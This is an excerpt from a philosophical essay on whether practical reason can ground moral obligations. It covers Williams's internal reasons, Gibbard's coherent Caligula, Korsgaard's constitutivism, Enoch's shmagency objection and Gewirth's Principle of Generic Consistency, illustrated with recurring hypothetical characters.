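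Williams counts loyalties, projects and habits of emotional response among a person's motives, as well as desires, and they needn't be selfish. He also thinks deliberation involves more than finding means to ends. A woman who wants an entertaining evening may have to decide what would count as one. She may find a way to fit two plans into the same day, or decide which of two conflicting wishes matters more to her. If she imagines an outcome vividly, she may lose her desire for it or acquire a new one. She may also discover that a desire rests on a mistake. Williams says that a man who wants gin, and doesn't realise that his glass contains petrol, has no reason to drink what is in it, though he thinks he does.

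Williams argues against external reasons using the example of Owen Wingrave, a character from a Henry James story. All of Owen's male ancestors were soldiers, and his family insist that he has a reason to join the army, but he hates everything about military life. Williams thinks that a reason for a person to act must be something that could explain his acting. The supposed reason is meant to hold even while Owen has no inclination to enlist, so it couldn't by itself explain his enlisting. He would also have to come to believe in it and be moved by that belief.

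Owen's family might give him the motive with a rousing speech, but that wouldn't show that their claim was true. A defender of external reasons needs Owen to acquire the motive by deliberating correctly. If he could reach it by deliberating from his present motives, the reason would be internal. If he couldn't, it is hard to see what he could deliberate from. Williams concludes that claims about external reasons are false, incoherent or a misleading way of saying something else, and that their suggestion of irrationality is "bluff".

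Williams restated the view in *Internal reasons and the obscurity of blame* (1995, online 2010). His best-known illustration is a man who treats his wife badly. A critic tells him that he has a reason to be nicer to her because she is his wife, and he replies that he doesn't care. Suppose he also isn't afraid of losing her, wouldn't be ashamed if his friends knew, and isn't moved by any similar appeal. Williams thinks the critic can still call the man selfish, sexist and brutal, and say that it would be better if he changed, but can't truthfully say that he has a reason to change.

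Many people will still want to say that the man has a reason to treat his wife better, because her unhappiness seems to count against what he is doing whether or not he cares. Williams asks what this would mean. If it means that the man is irrational, Williams thinks it misdescribes him, since the trouble with a purely egoistic person "is not characteristically irrationality". Scanlon replied in 1998 that to call someone cruel is already to say that he ignores something he has reason to care about. If so, a critic can't call the man cruel but drop the claim that he has such a reason. *The Doctrine of Internal Reasons* points out that cases like this won't convince anyone who doesn't share the intuition, and sketches a different strategy, which looks for a flaw in the idea of a rationally sound deliberative route.

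That idea is vague. Williams allows that there is no sharp boundary between rational thought and inspiration or conversion, and he regards this as an advantage of his theory. The vagueness means we can seldom be sure that someone has no internal reason to behave better. When a patient denies any interest in his health, we still tell him he has a reason to take his medicine, often because we suspect he does want to be well. Ben may be like this patient. We know he has all the facts about the dog's suffering, but not whether he has ever imagined it vividly. If imagining it would make him want to stop, he already has a reason to stop.

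### The ideally coherent Caligula

Allan Gibbard imagined someone who could make no such discovery. His ideally coherent Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer. He makes no mistake about the facts or in his reasoning, and he would still want this however carefully he deliberated.

Caligula brings out a conflict between three claims that many people find plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) calls it the central problem for theories like the Humean one:

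- A person has a reason to do something only if it would serve some desire of his, and the desire is the source of the reason.
- An act is wrong for a person only if he has a reason not to do it.
- Some acts are wrong for everyone, whatever they want.

If torture is wrong for everyone, it is wrong for Caligula, so he must have a reason to refrain. But on the Humean view he has no such reason, because refraining serves none of his desires.

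Philosophers have rejected each of the three claims. Gilbert Harman gave up the third, holding that moral duties vary with the agent. J. L. Mackie thought that moral judgements presuppose reasons that don't depend on desires, and that they are false because there are no such reasons. In 1972, Philippa Foot gave up the second, holding that Caligula acts wrongly but may have no reason to act otherwise. Foot's solution probably requires a Humean to give up the least, because it preserves our ordinary condemnation of Caligula. But it does abandon the claim that every rational mind has a reason to do what morality requires. Many philosophers think this gives up too much and reject the first claim instead.

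Sharon Street accepts the Humean verdict on Caligula as part of a general theory of reasons, Humean constructivism. Schwartz and Velasco (2019) describe constructivism's central idea as the view that normative claims are true because of agents' practical commitments. In Street's version, whether a person has a reason to do something depends on what follows from her own values together with the non-normative facts. Some requirements follow from valuing anything. For example, a man who sees no reason at all to take the steps he knows are necessary for an end doesn't really value that end. But Street thinks that no particular values follow from valuing as such, while Korsgaard, also a constructivist, thinks that moral values do.

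Caligula's values imply nothing in favour of stopping, so Street accepts that he has no reason to stop. If torture serves his aim best, he has most reason to torture. She tries to make this easier to accept by pointing out how strange he would have to be. The real emperor had mixed motives, as humans do, and probably had reasons to behave better. An agent whose whole outlook centred coherently on the suffering of others would be more like an alien than like any tyrant we know of. Other people would also have excellent reasons to stop him. These points make the conclusion less shocking, but his victims still can't point to any reason that he is overlooking.

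A realist will say that they can, because normative truths don't depend on anyone's values and Caligula fails to recognise them. Street replies that the realist has no good reason to think she has recognised them herself. There are countless coherent sets of values, including those of a man who lives to count blades of grass, and if the truth is independent of all of them, holding the right one looks like winning a lottery. *Moral lottery* (2011), a blog reply to Street, questions the comparison. We know that each lottery ticket has the same chance of winning, but it isn't clear why we should give every system of values the same chance of being true. If we needn't, a realist may be confident that agony is bad. But Caligula could be equally confident in his own values, and the reply doesn't show how to persuade him otherwise.

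The emotivists of the early twentieth century thought that moral judgements express emotions, and they agreed with Hume about final ends. Smith (2025), in *The Ethics of Agency*, recounts that they thought two people who agree on the facts but disagree about fundamental moral principles differ only in what they desire. Neither can correct the other, though one may change the other's desires by non-rational persuasion. After the Second World War, many philosophers found this far too weak an account of what divided the Allies from the Nazis and looked for an alternative. Their dissatisfaction doesn't refute Hume, but it is a reason to examine his premises closely before accepting his conclusions.

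### Does doubt about motives stand on its own?

In *Skepticism about Practical Reason* (1986), Christine Korsgaard distinguished two doubts about practical reason. One concerns content, or whether any rational principles could tell people what to do beyond pursuing what they already want. The other concerns motivation, or whether reason could ever move anyone to act. Hume seems to use the doubt about motivation to support the doubt about content, arguing that reason can't tell us which ends to have because it can't move us. Korsgaard argues that the doubt about motivation instead depends on the doubt about content.

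She begins by granting that a genuine reason must be able to motivate a rational person. But rage, grief, exhaustion or depression can stop even a rational person from doing what he knows he has reason to do, including taking the means to something he wants. If a depressed man wants to keep his job and doesn't get out of bed, we conclude that he has a reason to get up but isn't responding to it. So a consideration can be a reason for someone even if it leaves him unmoved, because he may be failing to respond rationally.

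Suppose some principle of reason forbids everyone from treating others cruelly. Williams's husband would then be like the man who stays in bed, and his indifference would be a failure of rationality. A Humean who denies this has to argue that there is no such principle. It isn't enough to point out that the husband doesn't care, because both sides agree about that.

Korsgaard's objection is a good one against anyone who thinks the psychology of motivation settles the matter. It doesn't refute Williams's definition of a reason or show that there are moral principles of reason, and Korsgaard doesn't claim that it shows there are. Williams later said that if the demands of morality were implicit in practical reason itself, as Kant believed, every rational deliberator could reach them from his existing motives, whatever those were, and so everyone would have an internal reason to be moral. He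 doubted that Kant could show this.

### Why take the means?

Most Humeans accept one principle of practical reason, that people ought to take the necessary means to their ends. This principle appears to need no judgement about which ends are worth having, but Wallace and Kiesewetter point out that it is itself an objective norm. A person who violates it is open to criticism whether or not he wants to comply. If a Humean rejects moral norms because he thinks no norm can bind people regardless of their desires, he needs to explain why this one can.

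In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason* (1997), Korsgaard argues that desires alone can't explain the instrumental principle, which says that people ought to take the means to their ends. One of her examples is Howard, who needs a course of injections now if he is to live past fifty. He wants to live, but he refuses the injections because needles horrify him. If his end is whatever he wants most, and we judge what he wants most by what he does, then his end is to avoid needles and he has taken the means to it. By the same reasoning, whenever anyone failed to take the means to something, we would conclude that they wanted something else more. Nobody could then violate the principle, and it makes little sense to say that people ought to follow a principle they can't break.

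A Humean could say instead that Howard's end is still to live past fifty, even though his horror is stronger at the moment. But the Humean then needs something other than the strength of Howard's desires to determine which of them sets the end he ought to serve. Korsgaard thinks that a person must regard an end as worth pursuing, or commit himself to it, before he can be required to take the means. She concludes that the means-end principle cannot be the only principle of practical reason.

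One Humean response is to give up the principle. Hume's own text arguably supports this response. He criticises people who misjudge the means to their ends, but someone who knows the means and doesn't take them has made no false judgement. Wallace and Kiesewetter suggest that the historical Hume may have been sceptical about all forms of practical reason. This position is consistent, but it is far from what most Humeans want to say, since they think Howard may be irrational.

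James Dreier defends the means-end principle in *Humean Doubts about the Practical Justification of Morality* (1997). Suppose that Elena wants to catch a train and knows that she must leave now, but wanting to catch it doesn't incline her to leave. Giving her a further desire, to do whatever serves her ends, wouldn't help, because she isn't moved to do what serves her desires. The difficulty resembles Lewis Carroll's puzzle about a tortoise who accepts the premises of an argument but not the conclusion. Adding the rule of inference as another premise doesn't help, because the tortoise would still need to follow a rule to infer anything from that premise.

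Dreier concludes that the means-end principle has a special status because nobody could have reasons for action without it. Someone who doesn't care about chess can get a reason to follow its rules by coming to want to play. But no desire could give Elena a reason to follow the means-end principle, because a desire gives reasons only to people who already follow it. A Humean can therefore accept this one norm without accepting others, as long as agents can do without the others. Caligula appears to do very well without moral norms. Unlike Elena, who can't leave the house, he forms plans, carries them out and corrects his mistakes.

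The reply explains why the principle isn't just one more thing that a person may or may not care about. But Howard, who follows the principle most of the time like everybody else, can accept that nobody could ignore it altogether and still want to know what is wrong with breaking it once. Dreier's defence also means that Humeans arguing against Kant can no longer reject a moral principle just because it would bind people regardless of what they want. They have to show that an agent could really lack the principle, and Kantians think that Caligula only appears to lack it.

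### Reasons that any desire would support

Mark Schroeder, in *Slaves of the Passions* (2007), tries to keep all three claims that the Caligula example seemed to show were inconsistent. He starts with cases in which desires obviously matter. Ronnie loves dancing and Bradley can't stand it, so the fact that there will be dancing at tonight's party is a reason for Ronnie to go and for Bradley to stay away. Schroeder explains this by proposing that a fact is a reason for someone to do something if it helps explain why doing it would promote what that person desires. An act promotes an outcome, in his sense, if it makes the outcome more likely than doing nothing would.

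Ronnie's reason depends on a particular desire, but Schroeder suggests that some acts promote the object of any desire. Forming true beliefs may be an example, since people are generally more likely to get what they want if they are right about how the world works. If moral reasons were like this, everyone with any desire would have them. They would still depend on desires, as Humeans say, but nobody could lose them by wanting something else.

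Because the theory requires so little for something to count as a reason, it implies that people have a great many reasons. Schroeder accepts, for instance, that you have a reason to eat your car, because it contains the iron you need in your diet. He thinks this sounds absurd only because the reason is so weak. When people say there is "no reason" to do something, they usually mean there is none worth considering.

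The main objection is that the acts morality requires don't seem to promote every desire, or don't promote it in the right way. Caligula wants other people to suffer. Sparing a prisoner might serve that desire if the prisoner then lived to suffer more, but that is hardly the moral reason Caligula was supposed to have. The prisoner's pain ought to count against torture, but it helps explain why torture promotes what Caligula wants, so on Schroeder's definition it is a reason for him to continue.

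Even if some other fact gave Caligula a reason to stop hurting the prisoner, that reason might be as weak as the reason to eat a car. Schroeder holds that a reason's weight depends on how much weight it is correct to give it in deliberation, and that this depends on further reasons that all deliberators share. He denies that weight depends on the strength of the desire behind the reason or on how much the act would promote that desire. To show that Caligula should stop, Schroeder would need shared reasons for giving the prisoner's pain more weight than the pleasure of causing it. Those reasons also have to come from desires, and Caligula's own desires favour the opposite weighting.

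## Kant and Korsgaard: morality as a condition of rational choice

Kant would have expected Caligula to be a problem for Schroeder's theory, because the theory bases moral reasons on desires. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he looks for a principle that binds a person whatever her ends are, which he calls a categorical imperative. A hypothetical imperative applies to a person only because she has a certain end. For example, the advice to leave now applies to Elena because she wants to catch a train.

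Kant begins by removing from a principle everything that would appeal only to someone with a particular desire. "Deal honestly, so that customers come back", for example, can guide only people who want customers. The principle that remains can't recommend any end, and Kant thinks it can require only that people act on principles fit to be laws, which hold for everyone alike. In his terms, this removes the principle's matter and leaves the form of law.

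Later in the book, Kant reaches the same conclusion from the idea of freedom. The will is a kind of cause, and causes operate according to laws. A will that followed no law would be random rather than free. But a free will can't take its law from outside itself, and Kant counts a person's inclinations as outside because she doesn't choose to have them. So a free will must give itself a law. Since no given end supplies the content, the only requirement is again that the will's principle have the form of law. Without claiming to prove that anyone is free, Kant argues that people have to regard themselves as free when they deliberate, because nobody can decide what to do while thinking that something else has already settled the matter.

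### The lying promise

Kant turns this requirement into a test of maxims. A maxim is the principle on which someone acts, and a full statement of it includes the act, the circumstances and the purpose. A person may act on a maxim only if she can also will that everyone act on it.

In Kant's best-known example, a man needs money. Call him Felix. Nobody will lend to him unless he promises to pay the money back, and he knows he won't be able to. The test has four steps:

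1. Felix states his maxim: whenever I need money, I will borrow it by promising to repay, though I know I never will.
2. He imagines a world in which everyone acts on this maxim as reliably as stones fall, and everyone knows it.
3. He asks whether his plan would work there. It wouldn't, because lenders would laugh at anyone who promised to repay them.
4. He concludes that he can't will the maxim and that world together. In willing the maxim, he wills to get money by promising. In willing the world, he wills that promises get nobody any money.

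Korsgaard, in a 1985 article on the test, describes the fault in Felix's method as a practical contradiction. Kant isn't objecting that a world without trust would be unhappy. The method works only because other people don't use it, so Felix would defeat his own purpose by making it universal. On this reading, the test relies on the means-end principle, which most Humeans accept.

Felix can answer that he does not want everyone to lie. He wants to be an exception, and he can want that without inconsistency. Failing the test makes him irrational only if reason already requires him to act on principles that could be laws for everyone. The example of the lying promise illustrates that requirement, but only the argument about law and freedom could justify it.

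### Maxims that get the wrong result

The test also seems to rule out harmless plans. Suppose Grace plays tennis at ten on Sunday mornings because her neighbours are in church and the courts are empty. If everyone did the same, the courts would be full and her plan would fail. By the reasoning used against Felix, she is doing something wrong.

Other plans pass when they should fail. Felix could restrict his maxim to red-haired men called Felix who need money on the third of May. Lenders would go on trusting promises even if everyone who met these conditions lied, because hardly anyone would meet them. The restricted maxim therefore passes, although Felix would be telling the same lie to the same lender.

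Kantians reply that neither maxim describes what the person is really doing. Onora O'Neill, for example, takes a maxim to be the underlying intention that guides a person's more specific choices. Felix would still tell the lie if it were the fourth of May or if his hair were brown, so these details play no part in his reasoning. Grace would move her game if the courts filled up on Sundays. Her maxim is to play when the courts are free, and everyone can adopt that.

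This is a good reply in both cases, but it makes the result of the test depend on which description of a choice is right. The same problem arose with Maurice's holidays, where describing the options finely enough could make any preferences transitive. Kantians have an advantage over the Humean with this problem, because they can ask what the agent would do if a detail changed. But some people do care about odd details, so a swindler who sincerely refuses to lie on any other day of the year would still pass the test.

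*Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) presents a logic of the universal law formula for artificial agents that reason about morality. It evaluates an action together with the agent's purpose, and programmers would have to supply fewer moral intuitions than in other approaches. Someone would still have to state the maxim correctly for the logic to be useful.

Ben's case raises a different problem. His maxim is to leave strangers to drown because he wants them dead. Letting someone drown, unlike making a promise, doesn't depend on trust, so his method would work just as well if everyone used it. Kant has a further check for maxims like this, which he applies to a prosperous man who decides never to help anyone. A world of such people could exist, but Kant thinks the man can't will it, because he may one day need help himself. The same argument could be made to Ben, who may one day need rescuing.

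Ben may reply that he accepts the risk. In her work on Kant's duty of mutual aid, Barbara Herman argues that a human being can't accept it in good faith. Some ends aren't his to give up, such as keeping the abilities he needs to pursue any ends at all, and he can't be sure of securing these alone. This makes Ben's reply look less rational than he supposes. But Herman's argument relies on human weakness. A rational being who could never need rescuing would not have this reason to reject a world without rescuers, so the check doesn't apply to every rational being.

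### Korsgaard's argument from reflection

Korsgaard finds a further gap in Kant's argument. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she concludes that Kant has shown only that a free will must act on some law, not that the law must be one that all rational beings could share. A woman who always follows her strongest desire, or always does what is best for her own life as a whole, is also acting on a law of a kind. Korsgaard tries to close the gap by examining what people have to value in themselves.

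Suppose a nurse named Nadia wants to go home early. A dog that wanted to leave would just leave, but Nadia can notice her desire and ask whether it is a reason to go. Korsgaard thinks that once Nadia asks this, the strength of her desire can't settle the question, and she needs a principle for endorsing or rejecting the desire.

Korsgaard traces such principles to what she calls a practical identity, a description under which a person values herself and finds her life worth living. Nadia thinks of herself as a nurse, a mother and a Catholic. A nurse can't abandon a patient mid-shift, and if Nadia did, she would to some extent stop being the person she takes herself to be. Korsgaard thinks obligations get their force from this threat to a person's identity.

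Nadia could give up nursing, and she may be a Catholic only because her parents were. But if she gave up every identity of this kind, she would have no reason to do anything. She needs some identity because she is a reflective creature who must have reasons in order to act, not because she is a nurse or a Catholic. Korsgaard calls this reflective nature her humanity. If Nadia treats her identities as important because she needs them, she is treating her humanity as important. Korsgaard infers that anyone who values anything must value their own humanity.

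Katsafanas (2018) explains in *Constitutivism about Practical Reasons* why Street rejects this inference. Street agrees that nobody can value a thing while consciously thinking there is no reason at all to value it. But Nadia can justify her commitment to nursing by citing something else she values, such as relieving pain, and justify that by citing something else again. Street thinks a person can hope for no more than a web of values that support one another, and that nobody has to justify the whole web by appeal to the value of humanity.

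One can also doubt the inference because thirst makes water worth having, yet a thirsty person needn't value her thirst. Perhaps Nadia's need for reasons makes identities worth having in the same way. A Kantian can reply that Nadia could happily wish her thirst away, but she would have to use her capacity to judge what is worth having in order to wish that capacity away. This shows that she can't do without the capacity while she deliberates, but not that she must value it as an end.

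### The Mafioso and private reasons

Caligula might accept that his own humanity is valuable and care nothing for anyone else's. Korsgaard sees that consistency alone doesn't rule this out. If his humanity gives him reasons, consistency requires him to admit that his prisoner's humanity gives the prisoner reasons. But he can admit this without sharing those reasons, just as a chess player can admit that her opponent has a reason to take her queen without having a reason to let him.

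Korsgaard therefore denies that reasons are private. Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that a language that only one person could understand is impossible, because nothing would distinguish using a word correctly from seeming to. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, can exist only where people can share them. She supports this with everyday exchanges. If someone calls your name in the street, you have a reason to stop, and if you walk on, you are ignoring her. When a student and a teacher look for a time to meet, each treats the other's commitments as relevant to what they should do.

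Critics reply that "public" has two meanings here. When the drowning man shouts for a rope, Ben hears words and not just noise, and he understands why the man wants it. Wittgenstein's argument, if it succeeds, shows that other people must be able to understand a person's reasons, but it doesn't follow that they must act on them.

In a better example from Korsgaard, a victim asks her tormentor how he would like it if somebody did the same to him. Korsgaard thinks he would resent it as well as dislike it, which means he would think his pain gave the other person a reason to stop. He then needs to explain why his own pain gives other people reasons but his victim's doesn't. Many real bullies are probably in this position. The argument doesn't work against a man who would struggle to stay alive but wouldn't blame anyone for watching him drown. In her later work, Korsgaard argues that even he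 must share reasons with himself at other times, because he can't carry out a plan unless he later accepts his earlier reasons for it. He may well agree, but reply that this doesn't commit him to sharing reasons with other people, since his earlier self was also him.

G. A. Cohen's objection concerns practical identity. In a commentary in the same volume, he describes an idealised Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour and rejects the Golden Rule. When the code requires something hideous, he may find it hard to do, but he would feel that he couldn't live with himself if he refused, just as Nadia would if she left her patient. If Nadia's feeling shows that she has a real obligation, his seems to show that he has one too.

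Korsgaard grants that the Mafioso's obligations are in a sense real, because he endorses the identity that gives rise to them. But she thinks reflection requires him to keep asking for reasons until no further question remains, and he has stopped too early. If he went on to ask why he should live by his code, he would discover that he values it only because he is human, and would see that he must value other people's humanity too. So he has a deeper obligation to give up the life that the code belongs to.

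This is a coherent answer, and it fits the way people sometimes leave such lives. But it assumes that further reflection would lead him to value the humanity of others, and Korsgaard can establish that only if reasons are public. If reasons can stay private, the Mafioso can answer every question by referring to his own humanity, and he need not change his mind however long he reflects.

### Norms that come with acting

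In *Self-Constitution* (2009), Korsgaard starts instead from what it is to act, an approach called constitutivism. Constitutivists hold that some norms bind every agent because accepting them is part of being an agent.

Katsafanas explains constitutive aims with chess. A person who moves the pieces legally but makes no effort to win or draw isn't really playing. Everyone who plays chess aims at checkmate, at least among other things, and having this aim is part of what makes the activity chess. An aim that meets both conditions is constitutive of the activity. Katsafanas adds the premise that an aim gives a person reasons to do what would achieve it. A player therefore has a reason to move her rook if doing so would bring checkmate closer.

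If action as such had a constitutive aim, every agent would have reasons of this kind, whatever else she wanted. David Velleman suggests that all actions, even ones as different as walking to a shop, robbing it and taking a nap, share the aim of understanding what one is doing. A man who wants coffee understands what he is doing if he goes to the kitchen and pours a cup, but not if he pours the whole pot down the sink.

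Korsgaard looks for a constitutive principle rather than an aim. On Katsafanas's account, her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A movement is someone's action only if it comes from her as a unified whole, unlike a twitch.
2. It comes from her as a unified whole only if the principle she acts on unifies her.
3. Only the categorical imperative fully unifies an agent.
4. So the categorical imperative governs every action.

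If acting required full unity, Felix's lying promise wouldn't be an action, and nobody could hold him responsible for it. Korsgaard allows for degrees of unity, so a bad action is still an action, but a defective one. On her view, someone who acts on her strongest desire and someone who always does the honourable thing have different degrees of unity. This solves the problem about Felix, but if a moderate degree of unity is enough for acting, Ben can ask why he should want more.

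He can also ask in what sense he is divided, since his preferences are complete and transitive, he pursues a single end, and he has no regrets. Korsgaard needs to show that such a life must lack unity in a way that matters to the person living it.

### Why be an agent?

David Enoch made a more general objection in his 2006 article *Agency, Shmagency*. He grants, for the sake of argument, that action has a constitutive aim and that morality follows from it. He then imagines a sceptic who is told that he won't count as an agent unless he aims to constitute himself as a unified agent. In a speech quoted by Ferrero (2009), in *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency*, the sceptic replies, "I am perfectly happy being a shmagent". A shmagent is very like an agent but lacks whatever is constitutive of agency, and it performs shmactions instead of actions.

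Enoch developed the objection in *Shmagency Revisited*, a chapter of *New Waves in Metaethics* (2011). Suppose someone enjoys arranging chess pieces because they look beautiful. If we tell her that a certain arrangement would break the rules and so wouldn't count as playing chess, she can rationally say "So what?", because she never claimed to be playing.

Even a real player needs a reason to play. Silverstein (2015), in *The Shmagency Question*, gives the example of a chess game in a building about to collapse. Advancing the rook may be the correct move, but the player should leave the building. Enoch adds that a player's early moves in a chess game also fit any number of invented games, including one in which checkmate counts only if the opponent is looking away, and she has no reason to try to win that game. Enoch concludes that an activity's constitutive aim gives a person reasons only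 if she has a reason to engage in the activity.

Constitutivists face a dilemma. If nobody has a reason to be an agent, the norms of agency have no more authority than the rules of an invented game. If people do have such a reason and it doesn't come from agency, constitutivists haven't explained where all reasons come from.

Ferrero replies that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, it is the largest activity, since playing chess, giving it up and taking up something else are all exercises of agency. Second, a person can't step back from agency to consider whether to be an agent, as she can with chess, because considering reasons is itself something agents do. Even someone contemplating suicide is still acting as an agent, because she is looking for a good enough reason. A sceptic who seriously asks for reasons is therefore already taking part in the practice he claims not to care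 about. Velleman similarly argues that anyone who asks why he should try to make sense of himself, which is Velleman's version of the aim, shows that he is already trying to.

Enoch doesn't think this answers the question. He describes himself as a grudging patriot, who believes patriotism is morally unjustified but can't help being moved by the flag and by the success of his country's tennis team. The fact that he cares, and can't stop caring, doesn't show that he should. In the same way, even if no agent can avoid caring about the aim of agency, it remains open whether anyone has a reason to care.

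Enoch also thinks it is a mistake to treat the sceptic as an opponent who needs a stable position. He imagines a philosopher who writes a paper arguing that philosophers shouldn't write papers. She may be inconsistent, but her arguments could still be good, and other philosophers who write papers would have to answer them. The shmagent is likewise a way of presenting a problem that agents have with their own commitments. Ferrero could show that nobody can occupy the shmagent's position and still not have shown that the norms of agency have authority.

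In another defence, Velleman argues that a request for reasons is incomplete unless it refers to some constitutive aim, just as "How can I play well?" is incomplete until the speaker indicates which game he means. On this view, someone who asks whether to care about agency, without referring to any such aim, hasn't yet asked a question. Enoch replies that "Why should I care about understanding myself?" doesn't sound incomplete in the way the question about playing well does. He accepts that a strong enough theory could justify overruling this impression, but he doubts that Velleman's is strong enough. He also leaves room for the bolder claim that having a reason simply consists in standing in the right relation to the aim of agency, though he doesn't think anyone has developed it yet.

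### Can constitutivists do without a reason to be an agent?

Silverstein agrees with Enoch that inescapability won't rescue constitutivism, because agency isn't inescapable. People escape it whenever they fall asleep. A person can't deliberately stop being an agent without performing an action first, but that doesn't make agency inescapable. Silverstein can't leave his office without first doing something in it, such as moving his chair towards the door, but he can still leave.

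Silverstein thinks "Why be an agent?" has two versions. An agent can ask it about herself, as people do when they wonder whether to take a general anaesthetic or throw themselves on a grenade to save their comrades. These are ordinary practical questions, and the norms of agency may recommend either act. The other version is supposed to come from someone who isn't an agent. Silverstein argues that asking what one's reasons are makes sense only from an agent's point of view. If he is right, constitutivists have left no question about reasons unanswered.

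Leffler (2019), in *New Shmagency Worries*, is less confident that the standpoint outside agency can be ignored. He agrees that an agent who tries to become a shmagent defeats himself, but argues that the standard reply overlooks shmagents who are already outside agency and are considering whether to become agents.

Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, gives a simpler reply. She allows that a shmagent could ask for a reason to be an agent, since a being that never acted might still think clearly, understand the concept of a reason, and take a theoretical interest in whether agents have a reason to be agents. But constitutivists don't need to provide one. Facts about agency might explain why many considerations are reasons without there being a further reason to be an agent, just as the surfaces of many objects can explain why those objects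 are red without there being a further red thing. If there were a reason to be an agent, constitutivists would have to explain it too, so it wouldn't help them.

This reply seems right, because Enoch's dilemma works only if the norms of agency must get their authority from some earlier reason, and nothing about explanation in general requires that. But the reply doesn't answer the comparison with games. Paakkunainen imagines a game of stealing food from children. It has rules and a way of winning, and the player can't stop playing, but none of this gives him a reason to steal the food. She accepts that constitutivists have to explain why agency creates reasons when this game doesn't, and argues only that they had this task before Enoch raised his objection.

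### Thin and rich agency

Enoch identifies a tension in constitutivism that remains even if the shmagent objection fails. Building more into agency lets a constitutivist derive more norms from it, but makes it less plausible that every agent fits the account. For example, when Enoch plays chess with his daughter, he follows the rules but doesn't care who wins. A theorist who insists that players must care about winning has to say that he isn't playing chess, which is hard to believe.

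The philosopher Evan Tiffany bases his version of the shmagency objection on this tension. He argues that constitutivists use "agency" in a minimal sense when they explain why nobody can reject the norms of agency, but in a much richer sense when they derive substantive norms. A shmagent can therefore admit that some minimal agency is inescapable and still deny that anything as substantial as morality follows from it.

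The objection fits the arguments above fairly closely. Ferrero's defence needs only an agent who can adjust her conduct to the reasons she recognises and exchange reasons with others. He says explicitly that he isn't trying to derive particular norms from this. Ben is an agent in Ferrero's sense, because he walked away from the river for a reason and could tell Ana what it was. But Korsgaard needs an agent whose principle every rational being could share. Ben can ask why he should be that kind of agent without giving up the practice of asking for reasons, so he isn't undermining his own question.

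Constitutivists could answer Tiffany by showing that minimal agency involves more than it appears to, as Gewirth and Smith try to do in different ways. Or they could claim that less follows from it. Velleman is more pessimistic than Korsgaard about deriving morality from agency, and calls his own strategy "Kinda Kantian". Paakkunainen counts Dreier among the constitutivists because Dreier thinks that being an agent involves a disposition to take the means to one's ends. Ben exercises that disposition when he leaves the rope on the bank.

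## Gewirth's and Smith's derivations of moral duties from agency

Tiffany's complaint was that constitutivists begin with a thin idea of agency and end with a rich one. Alan Gewirth and Michael Smith each wrote out a derivation in enough detail that a careful reader should be able to check whether this happens and, if so, at which premise. Gewirth begins with what anyone who acts must accept about her own action, and Smith begins with what an agent is. Both claim to reach duties towards other people without assuming anything moral. *The Magic of Constitutivism*, which Smith published in 2015, quotes Eric Wiland, who doubts all such projects and likens philosophers who extract reasons from agency to people who claim to pull rabbits out of hats.

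### Gewirth's argument

Gewirth calls his conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires every agent to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as her own. He calls these rights generic because a person needs freedom and well-being in order to act at all, whatever she is trying to do. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, summarise the main steps. In outline, Ben could go through the argument like this as he walks away from the river:

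1. I am acting voluntarily, for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I regard this purpose as good, in that I value it enough to pursue it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to pursue any purpose whatsoever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
5. So I have a right to them, and other people have a duty not to interfere.
6. I have this right simply because I am an agent.
7. So every agent has the same right.

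Gewirth claims that Ben can't accept the first line and reject the last without contradicting himself. Deryck Beyleveld, whose 1991 book defends the argument, says it gives the principle the same standing for any agent as the law of noncontradiction. Few moral philosophers make so strong a claim, and it fails if Ben can rationally reject even one step.

The agent concedes little by accepting the first four lines. Calling his purpose "good" doesn't imply that he morally approves of it, or even that he is glad to have it. A smoker who wishes she could stop still values the next cigarette enough to light it. The third line is a little less simple, because a hungry prisoner has little freedom or well-being and can still plan an escape. Action may require less of both than most people would want a right to, but everyone needs some.

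### From "I need" to "I have a right"

The fifth line is the first to mention other people's duties. Gewirth supports it by asking what would follow if Ben denied it. If nobody has a duty to leave Ben free, other people may interfere with him. But Ben has just accepted that he must have his freedom, whatever else he wants. Gewirth thinks Ben can't consistently accept this and also hold that others may take his freedom away.

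In a hypothetical fight between two gladiators, Marcus and Titus, the emperor will release whichever of them survives. Marcus needs to stay alive for every purpose he has, so he will do everything he can to stop Titus from killing him. But he can see that Titus needs to stay alive just as much, and he need not think that Titus would violate any duty by striking. Marcus can consistently think "I must live", which expresses what he is determined to achieve, and "Titus may strike", which means only that no rule forbids it. Bernard Williams made much the same objection to Gewirth in 1985. He thought that an agent would have to claim a right only if he were laying down rules for everyone, and that acting for a purpose doesn't commit anybody to doing that.

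The best defence of the step relies on the viewpoint from which Ben takes it. Gewirth calls his method "dialectically necessary", meaning that every line is a judgement an agent must make from her own practical point of view. So he is claiming that Ben has to assert a right to what he needs, not that needs create rights, and at this stage Ben can suppose that nobody else has such a right. Beyleveld also distinguishes an obligation that merely refers to other people from one that morally binds some particular person, and Ben's claim at line five is of the first, weaker kind. Gewirth says that the "ought" in "others ought not to stop me" has the same sense and the same criterion as the "ought" in "I ought to do this". If that criterion is what Ben needs, he is claiming only that others ought to leave him alone by the standard of his own needs.

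Marcus can accept that, by the standard of Marcus's own survival, Titus ought not to strike, without supposing that Titus cares about this standard. The defence therefore saves line five, but it gives Gewirth a weaker premise for the rest of his argument.

### From my claim to your duty

Gewirth next argues that Ben must base his claim only on the fact that he is an agent. If Ben based it on his intelligence instead, he would have to accept that he would have no right to freedom if he were less intelligent. But even then he would have purposes and need freedom to pursue them, so he would still have to make the claim. The same is true of any other quality. Being an agent is therefore enough to justify Ben's claim, and if it is enough for him, it is enough for every agent.

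This part of the argument is persuasive, but what it establishes for other people depends on what Ben claimed for himself. Suppose he claimed only that others ought to leave him alone by the standard of his needs. Consistency then requires him to accept that others ought to leave the stranger alone by the standard of the stranger's needs. He can accept this and ignore it, just as Korsgaard's chess player can admit her opponent's reasons without sharing them. The stranger's claim gives Ben a reason only if Ben's own claim gives reasons to other people, and he had no need to make such a claim.

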